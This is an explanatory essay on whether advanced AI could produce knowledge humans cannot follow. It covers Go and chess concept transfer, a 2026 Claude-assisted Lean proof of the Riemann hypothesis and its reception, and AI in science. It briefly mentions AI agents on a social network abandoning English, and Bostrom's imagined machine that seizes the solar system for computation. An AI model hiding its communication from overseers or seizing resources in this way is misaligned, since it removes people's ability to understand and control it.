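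McGinn and Deutsch disagree about how people form concepts of the physical world. McGinn says that people extend what they observe, and Deutsch says that they can simply make concepts up. McGinn concedes that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and that a mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers might find the problem of consciousness easy. The remaining question is whether people can ever think about brains that way, and neither the theory of computation nor the comparison with animals settles it.

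Another objection to Deutsch is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Psychologists usually put the limit at about four separate items. A person can write down all the parts of an idea with fifty interacting components, but can still consider only a few of them at a time. Compression gets around the limit when the components group naturally into larger ones, as letters do into words, but nobody has shown that the parts of every true theory group this way. Deutsch could answer that people may one day enlarge their working memory with implants, but his claim about people would then depend on changing what a person is.

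If Deutsch is right, every idea that seems beyond human understanding is either one people haven't learned yet or one too long to learn in a lifetime. But an explanation that takes 10,000 years to absorb is as useless to a living scientist as one she could never absorb.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

Some formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, are strong enough to describe how computer programs run. In any such system, no computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

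If there were such a function, *f*, every theorem of *n* symbols would have a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. To find out whether a statement of *n* symbols is a theorem, a program could calculate *f*(*n*), write out every string of up to that many symbols, and check whether each one was a valid proof of the statement. There would be finitely many strings, so the search would end, and if it found no proof, none would exist. The program would therefore decide, for every statement, whether the system can prove it.

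Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide which statements have proofs. If a program stops, a strong enough system can prove that it stops by setting out the run step by step. If the system proves only true statements, it never proves that a program stops when the program in fact runs forever. A program that could decide which statements have proofs could therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible, so the function *f* cannot exist.

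The result holds however high the limit is. If *f*(*n*) is 10⁸⁰ times *n*, where 10⁸⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, some theorem still has no proof within that limit. A proof exists in the system, but it is too long for anyone to ever write down.

An ASI could not write down such a proof either, so these extreme cases don't distinguish superintelligence from people. To do that, a theorem's shortest proof would have to be too long for a person but short enough for a machine. The argument doesn't establish how many such theorems exist, and it doesn't apply to any particular conjecture. The theorems it yields may be artificial statements about obscure programs, while the theorems people care about may mostly have proofs of a manageable length.

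Proof length also depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously, and mathematicians might accept a new axiom for that reason. Length is a poor measure of what people understand. Mathematicians know how the 200-terabyte proof works because they designed the search that produced it, but they don't know why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular, and there may be no reason. Even a three-page proof would not help a reader who doesn't know the concepts it uses.

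### What Go players learned from machines

Games provide the best evidence on whether people can learn from a superhuman system, because programs have beaten the best players for years and the records are complete. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where conventional teaching held that it would give away too much territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated that a professional would play there about once in 10,000 times. The move startled Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites the move as a leading example of knowledge that a machine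 had and people did not.

Go players could appreciate move 37 afterwards with ordinary human minds. They could see the stone and replay what followed, and they began to study how programs played. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on their play. The study covered more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. Each move was scored using a superhuman program called KataGo. If KataGo estimated a 55% chance of winning with its own preferred move and 52% with the player's, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

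For 66 years the scores barely changed. They rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not already in their records. Allowing for differences between players and stages of the game, these new moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before the programs appeared and 0.09 below afterwards. The other moves improved by 0.60 points, so new moves improved by about 1.1 points. Players also left the recorded sequences sooner than expected from the previous trend.

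Go players might have memorised the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of all those in the period, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where there was little to memorise because some 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent by move 21. It also improved in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they dated from before 2016. The later human moves still looked nearly as new as they had without the added games.

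So professionals seem to have learned something general that they could apply in unfamiliar positions. The data cannot show exactly what caused the change, because every professional went through it at the same time, which left no comparison group. An improvement of about a point also doesn't mean that players can now judge positions as accurately as KataGo. They learned what they could of its play, mostly by looking at its moves and working out the reasons for themselves.

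### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for individual ideas that a machine had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to people. They studied AlphaZero, which had learned chess without any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. But Schut and colleagues found signs that it had also learned something beyond human concepts. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games.

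To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero had chosen in a position with worse lines it had considered. At each step *t* the network represents the position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers then looked for a second list, *v*, that told the two lines apart:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

z⁺ belongs to the chosen line and z⁻ to a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so it must be at least as high throughout the chosen line as in the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, leaves most entries at zero, which keeps the concept simple.

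This produced many candidates, including known ideas and patterns that fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

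Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each player received a different set of three or four. They first solved puzzles that involved their concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new ones. They received no verbal explanation, and the puzzles were not labeled with their concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

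| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. These are small numbers, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The lesson may also have taught them only to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so it cannot separate that effect from learning the concepts.

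In one puzzle, the grandmaster develops a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster picked. This detour, which seems pointless, draws the pawn forward and leaves a weakness near Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, the most powerful piece, for a bishop and a knight, and has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

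Human players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new and went against principles they had absorbed over a lifetime. This looks like an idea they had not yet learned. However, the grandmasters still missed 27 of the final 51 puzzles, and the researchers cannot satisfactorily describe what they taught. They admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common for AlphaZero. A player can learn part of such a concept from examples without being able to explain it to anyone else.

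The experiment could not have found an idea closed to humans, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that failed the teachability test. Much of the discarded 97.6% may have been noise, so it can't be treated as knowledge beyond human reach. Chess also makes it unusually easy to learn from a machine, because the rules never change, the board is in plain view, and AlphaZero can demonstrate a concept with a move that every player can read. Schut and colleagues note that in other fields, people may need new language before they can learn a machine's concepts.

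### Science that nobody can follow

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that science may become like chess, where players trust engines whose moves they often cannot explain. Even if a machine published its findings in full, they might use concepts that don't correspond to human ones, because an AI scientist need not work within existing categories. This problem is separate from the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. Findings would become harder to understand if AI systems formed research communities and wrote mainly for one another. In early 2026, when users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, some of the agents stopped using English. Asimov Press admits that the site produced little of scientific value.

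Human scientists used to choose the questions even when their instruments and calculations were hard to follow. In some research, that role has already narrowed. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that with the most autonomous research systems, a scientist may do little more than set the objective, write the prompt and supervise. People who take no part in the intermediate steps also lose the chance to learn new concepts one at a time.

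Speed could produce a lasting gap even if humans could learn every idea. Asimov Press draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who described how scientific revolutions replace a field's basic concepts, usually over a generation or more. AI systems might do this in months. If a field takes a student five years to master and machines replace its central concepts every two years, she would never catch up, even though she could have learned any one version of the field. The effect on her would be almost the same as if the field were closed to humans in McGinn's sense.

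The usual reply is that people have never needed to understand something to use it. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully understand how these cause unconsciousness. Asimov Press itself gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take. After decades of use, scientists have not fully worked out its mechanism. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works even when nobody can explain how, because it compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't.

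Asimov Press answers that metformin came out of a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to trials. People understood the purpose of each step, even though they didn't know how the drug worked, and an AI discovery might have no such history. The distinction is fair, but doctors could still put an AI-designed drug through the same trials. The history matters more for deciding which drugs to try. Trials take years and need volunteers, so a hospital that received 10,000 unexplained candidates could test only a few. Without some idea of how the drugs worked, it would have to choose among them blindly or let the AI choose.

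An explanation also helps doctors predict a drug's side effects. Once Vane had shown that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which help protect the stomach lining, doctors could see why it causes stomach bleeding and why similar drugs would too. If nobody can explain how a drug works, doctors learn about such effects only from the patients who suffer them.

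## What AI systems proved in mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as code for the proof assistant Lean. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean confirmed that it was correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it. Asimov Press had warned of this situation, an important result that no person could follow. It lasted about two weeks, until mathematicians had written versions that a patient specialist could read.

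### The Riemann hypothesis

Of the first 100 whole numbers, 25 are prime, but of the first million only 78,498 are. Nobody has a simple rule for where the next prime will fall, but a smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

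Riemann's own statement concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value when *s* is greater than 1, and Riemann extended the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, so on a graph they all lie on one vertical line.

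Each of these zeros adds a wave to the smooth estimate of the number of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part β causes an error of roughly x^β in the estimated number of primes up to *x*. If *x* is 10¹⁶, a real part of 1/2 gives an error of about 100 million, and a real part of 7/8 gives an error a million times larger.

*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all of them on the line. That doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and long runs of examples have misled people in this subject before. For example, the smooth estimate is too high in every large count of primes anyone has made, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must eventually be too low. Still, most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true. Yates (2026) explains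 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that a proof confirms all of them.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

An unreleased version of Claude had already tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis. As a by-product, it showed that more than 67.25% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, a result Anthropic announced in August, according to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026). Scientific American judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that users of the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and expected one in 2035 just before it appeared.

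Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page remark on his website. Its timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result modelled on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. Alpöge made his breakthrough late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the next day he and Claude had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. The search took 41 days.

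By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation for the whole numbers. From then on, Claude supplied most of the surprising steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

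Their argument is modeled on Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. This version comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)⁵ has a fivefold zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

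Mathematicians test for repeated zeros by differentiating, but no ordinary form of differentiation works on whole numbers. The new proof seems to use repeated divisibility instead. A whole number that can be halved 20 times without a remainder is either 0 or at least 1,048,576, so a highly divisible number cannot be small unless it is 0. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out the proof in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size.

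The construction uses theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Alpöge and Claude apply many of them in a chain, and each link plays a role similar to that of a repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expects the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

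Some of this description may be wrong. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions used in this part of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he took his account of Claude's steps from a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that makes Claude, which had listed its shares on the stock market the day before. Outsiders have checked the proof, but the account of who contributed what comes mainly from him.

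### From code to written mathematics

At first, readers had only the code, 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 24,000 hours to read it, or 12 working years of 2,000 hours each. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

Several mathematicians objected to the way Alpöge released the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof didn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything. But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said the proof could rank among the greatest results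 in mathematics once people understood it, though he also told reporters that it was "slightly unsatisfying" for it to come from AI.

Alpöge had said that a written version would be unreadable because a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said the page count was a joke and apologised for the reactions it had caused. Some news outlets still repeated the figure in December. ITHome used it to estimate that a shorter version of the code would fill just under 1,300 pages, which has no basis if the original figure was a joke.

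Shorter versions and written explanations appeared quickly. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Root.cz and MeteoWeb (2026) describe the main ones.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | the complete proof |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | the main ideas, with gaps |
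| Luke Sernau's readable code | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | the complete proof, with notes for readers |
| Luke Sernau's compact code | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | the complete proof |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | late November | 1,155 pages | a reconstruction in ordinary mathematical language |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's exposition | late November | 1,687 pages | a reconstruction in ordinary mathematical language |
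| Olga Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | a proof that one inequality would imply the hypothesis |

Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, worked with colleagues and Claude to shorten the original. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most 8% of the code, and what remained would not compile. Sernau's group expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while the people gave direction and suggestions. Rubinstein checked the compact version by machine and found no errors, but no mathematician had read it through when it was released.

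Rubinstein's guide explains the ideas without completing the proof. One central step rests on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Rubinstein used AI systems from three companies to write the guide.

A group at the University of Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević went further and published what it believes was the first written account of the whole proof. Slijepčević told Srednja.hr, in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that at least ten summaries had appeared within a day of the release, but they covered only the outer 15% to 20% of the argument. The most valuable ideas seemed to be in the construction of the chain of theta lifts. Several dozen AI agents worked on that part for four days, and mathematicians gave them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. The written version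 also showed that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names don't appear in the code.

Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Her six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if an average of these samples stays below a certain rate of growth, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a single zero off the line would make the average swing above that limit. MeteoWeb points out that she doesn't prove that the average stays below it. That is the hardest part, and readers still need the full proof for it. The note is a useful introduction to the argument, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

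Slijepčević says that mathematicians now accept the proof as correct and understand its key elements well. His group has a stake in that judgement, and Root.cz reported around the start of December that no independent person had fully reviewed the long expositions. Slijepčević estimates that a professional mathematician would need several years to check the whole proof. No academic journal had published a complete readable account by December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

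So the parts of the proof that people have worked through were never closed to human minds in McGinn's sense. They were hard to follow because the proof was long and used theories that few people know all at once. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, letting other mathematicians absorb it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot manage the other three alone. The work in Zagreb fits his view, since the agents did most of the explaining but needed mathematicians to guide them. Tao also says that human proofs come with a "penumbra" of extra understanding, because the people who wrote them know what else they tried and why it failed. A machine's proof may lack this understanding even if it passes every check.

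### Length and depth

The size of the original code is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. ITHome reports that only 6.6% of it belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Sernau's compact version proves the same theorems. At five seconds a line, it would take less than three working weeks to read, compared with 12 years for the original, but someone reading at that speed would understand almost none of it.

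Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful comparison because specialists have understood its proof for three decades. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995 in two papers, one of them with Richard Taylor, which together fill about 130 pages. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude took eleven days to complete a Lean version of some 14 million lines, nearly as long as the original Riemann code.

AI systems also write at greater length than their ideas require. In October, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line. Radziwiłł called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written, and within weeks he said that he had reduced the argument to half a page. He was unusually well placed to do so because the work drew on techniques he had developed with the mathematician Alexander Dunn. Half a page is enough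 only for a reader who already knows those techniques, but most of the 49 pages still cannot have been new ideas.

A deep idea may also be very short. Claude's choice of √*X* for the length of the chain takes up one line.

It is harder to say whether the Riemann proof contains a fundamentally new concept. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern number theory, and the mathematician Filippo Nuccio thought it contained practically everything the field had produced in 50 years. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof used mostly familiar ideas that nobody had had the courage or foresight to put together. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI has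 conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance. In Boden's terms, the Riemann proof at least combines existing ideas on an extraordinary scale. It may do more than that, but mathematicians will have to understand the chain of theta lifts before they can tell.

### A rival proof and the prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he didn't trust AI companies' systems with his ideas. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who spent months examining the work, considers it credible and without major gaps. He supervised Masullo's doctorate, however, so he is not a neutral judge. An earlier attempt by Masullo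 did not hold up, and many specialists are waiting before they comment. Masullo himself says that the paper is not fit for submission, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

If Masullo's proof is right, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and Alpöge and Claude's achievement was to prove it in about a hundredth of the time. If it is wrong, the case that AI can prove things people can't is stronger, though a failed attempt would not show that people could never have succeeded.

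The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era". In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

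### The other results of 2026

In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. It concerns rules that use polynomials to move points. The rule (x, y) → (x + y², y), for instance, has the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y), which also uses only polynomials. The conjecture was that such an inverse exists whenever a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. For complex numbers, a counterexample has to send two different points to the same place, so anyone with algebra software can check one by multiplying out the determinant and applying the rule to both points.

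Finding such an example after nearly 90 years is impressive, but it may depend more on persistence than on new concepts. There are endless polynomials to try, and people get tired or lose confidence. Good judgement about where to look would also help, and we can't tell from the finished counterexample how much each contributed. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the example and check some of the calculations, so people could study the result from the start.

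The Navier-Stokes problem, another of the seven on the Clay list, is whether a smooth flow governed by the standard equations of fluid motion always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. This version is easier in one respect, because whoever constructs an example of breakdown can choose the force, though the official Clay statement also allows a smooth force in such an example.

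On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results obtained with several AI models. Lean has verified their result for the forced Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. That check does not cover OpenAI's proof. On 20 November the two announced a Navier-Stokes solution stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That two groups succeeded on the same day suggests the problem had come within reach of experts with good AI tools. The extent to which OpenAI's result came from insight rather than a very large search depends on how much computing its agents used and how many attempts failed.

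The clearest example of speed is OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 377 mathematical results, according to Superinteressante. No human group publishes at that rate. Its two quasi-Riemann manuscripts claim that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above a fixed limit, 7/8 in one and 11/12 in the other. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Dunn believed the 11/12 proof on 22 October but thought it too early to say whether it would help with the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude finished their proof 25 days later.

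Researchers cannot absorb results as fast as AI systems produce them. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) derives its bound from OpenAI's 7/8 result, which it states as an assumption because nobody checked the proof for that purpose. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because it was too complicated. The same month, according to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which would settle a long-standing question in geometry. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford complained that the nearly 100-page paper was badly written.

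### How close this comes to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said after the proof that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computing equipment to settle the hypothesis. One mathematician, working with an internal version of a commercial model, proved it in less than six weeks. This suggests that AI is more capable than forecasters believed. It also shows that the problem was a poor test for superintelligence, because a system well short of Bostrom's definition helped solve it.

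The DeepMind threshold is based on ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts, which is more than the Riemann hypothesis ever received. Many specialists spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to begin, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The 167 years without a proof therefore involved less work than it seems. Claude could also use mathematics published after 2010, which the human team in the threshold could not.

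Claude also had help from Alpöge, an exceptional number theorist. It did not prove the hypothesis when Anthropic first gave it the problem, but succeeded after he had led it to the right starting point. Anthropic may have improved the model in between, so we can't tell from this how much he contributed. But under the stricter definition of ASI, "human obsolescence", the system would have to do as well without him.

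Both definitions also require such ability in virtually every field. Mathematics is unusual because software can check whether an AI system has succeeded, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Weak mathematics helped to keep ChatGPT at Level 1 in 2023 on the grid from Morris and colleagues. If mathematics no longer limits such systems, their rating now depends on the skills in which they remain weak.

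## Whether AI can make discoveries in the natural sciences

Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He argued that AI now has enough intelligence to surpass the best people in every field but still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). If he is right, a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis needs only background knowledge and a laboratory to make comparable discoveries in physics or biology.

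### Wang's argument

According to Business Today, Wang's reasoning starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to excel at AIME, a mathematics competition for teenagers. Wang thinks the hardest AIME problems require more raw intellect than everyday engineering, coding or business. AI still could not do much of that everyday work, so he infers that it lacked something else, such as knowledge of the field or the ability to carry out long tasks. Researchers supplied these over the next two years, and AI became very good at coding and cybersecurity. "Lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck," he writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He expects the same pattern to recur at a higher level, because he considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field.

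Coding is a real precedent, but as in mathematics, a computer can check the work. It can run a program and show within seconds whether the program passes its tests. Wang also assumes that problems from every field lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that solves the hardest one can solve the rest. AI systems so far have solved some hard problems while failing at easier ones, which is evidence against that assumption.

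The scale leaves out facts that have to be measured, as Wang's favourite comparison shows. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, and he calls building one "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. In 1944, those physicists planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another. Then Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off too many stray neutrons. A bomb of this design would have blown itself apart before most of the metal reacted, so the laboratory dropped the design. Nobody could have derived that neutron rate from the theory of the time, however good their mathematics.

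Wang counts experimentation among the remaining obstacles, but it is a large part of the work in the natural sciences. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a proof assistant can check every step of a proof exactly, which also lets an AI company train a model on huge numbers of attempts. But a biologist whose experiment fails may not know whether the idea was wrong or the sample was contaminated.

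Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim than Wang. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, their usefulness in a science would depend on how cheaply and reliably people can test answers there. Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who builds robot scientists, gives some reasons for optimism in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). He says that scientific problems are narrow, so a system needs little knowledge of the wider world, and that nature, unlike opponents in business or war, doesn't try to deceive anyone. He still thinks people are better at physical understanding, at the unwritten skills of experimental work, and at judging which questions are important.

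Discoveries also differ in how much they require of the discoverer. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained why Uranus was straying from its calculated path by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This was a new hypothesis, but it fit within Newton's accepted theory of gravity. Johann Galle then searched a defined space, the patch of sky that Le Verrier had specified, and found Neptune on the first night. Le Verrier later showed that Mercury's orbit was also drifting, by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory allowed. He proposed another unseen planet, but none exists. Albert Einstein explained the drift in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory with general relativity.

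### Searching a defined space

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of AI in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to find each shape with experimental methods, such as X-ray crystallography, that Jedlička describes as labour-intensive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a public archive of roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years.

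In 2020, DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold in CASP, an independently run contest in predicting protein shapes. The organisers gave competitors the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard scores around 90 as comparable to experimental results. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

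King does not count AlphaFold's work as scientific autonomy. People chose the problem, the training data, the form of the answer and the measure of success. The archive it was trained on also held half a century of the know-how and experimentation that Wang says is missing elsewhere. AlphaFold could learn from this archive because biologists had deposited their results in a common format, and many fields have no such collection.

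AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, searches for computer programs. People give it a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. A language model proposes changes, the scoring program rates them, and the system builds on the best. One task was to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The school method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two-by-two grids in seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies four-by-four grids in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for grids of complex numbers. Genewein and colleagues also credit it with improvements to the circuits of chips in production.

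In searches like these, AI has found things that specialists had looked for and missed. The evidence is strong wherever a program can score the answers or a large archive can replace laboratory experiments. Elsewhere, researchers might be able to test answers in simulations, but Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody can simulate a new organism or a complex weather system precisely enough over long periods.

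### Finding a new hypothesis

Machines have proposed and tested hypotheses since the 2000s. King's group built a robot called Adam to study the genes of yeast, and gave it a logical description of what biologists already knew. Adam generated competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The group later confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam covered more of the scientific process than most AI systems do now, but it could consider only hypotheses that its designers' logic could express.

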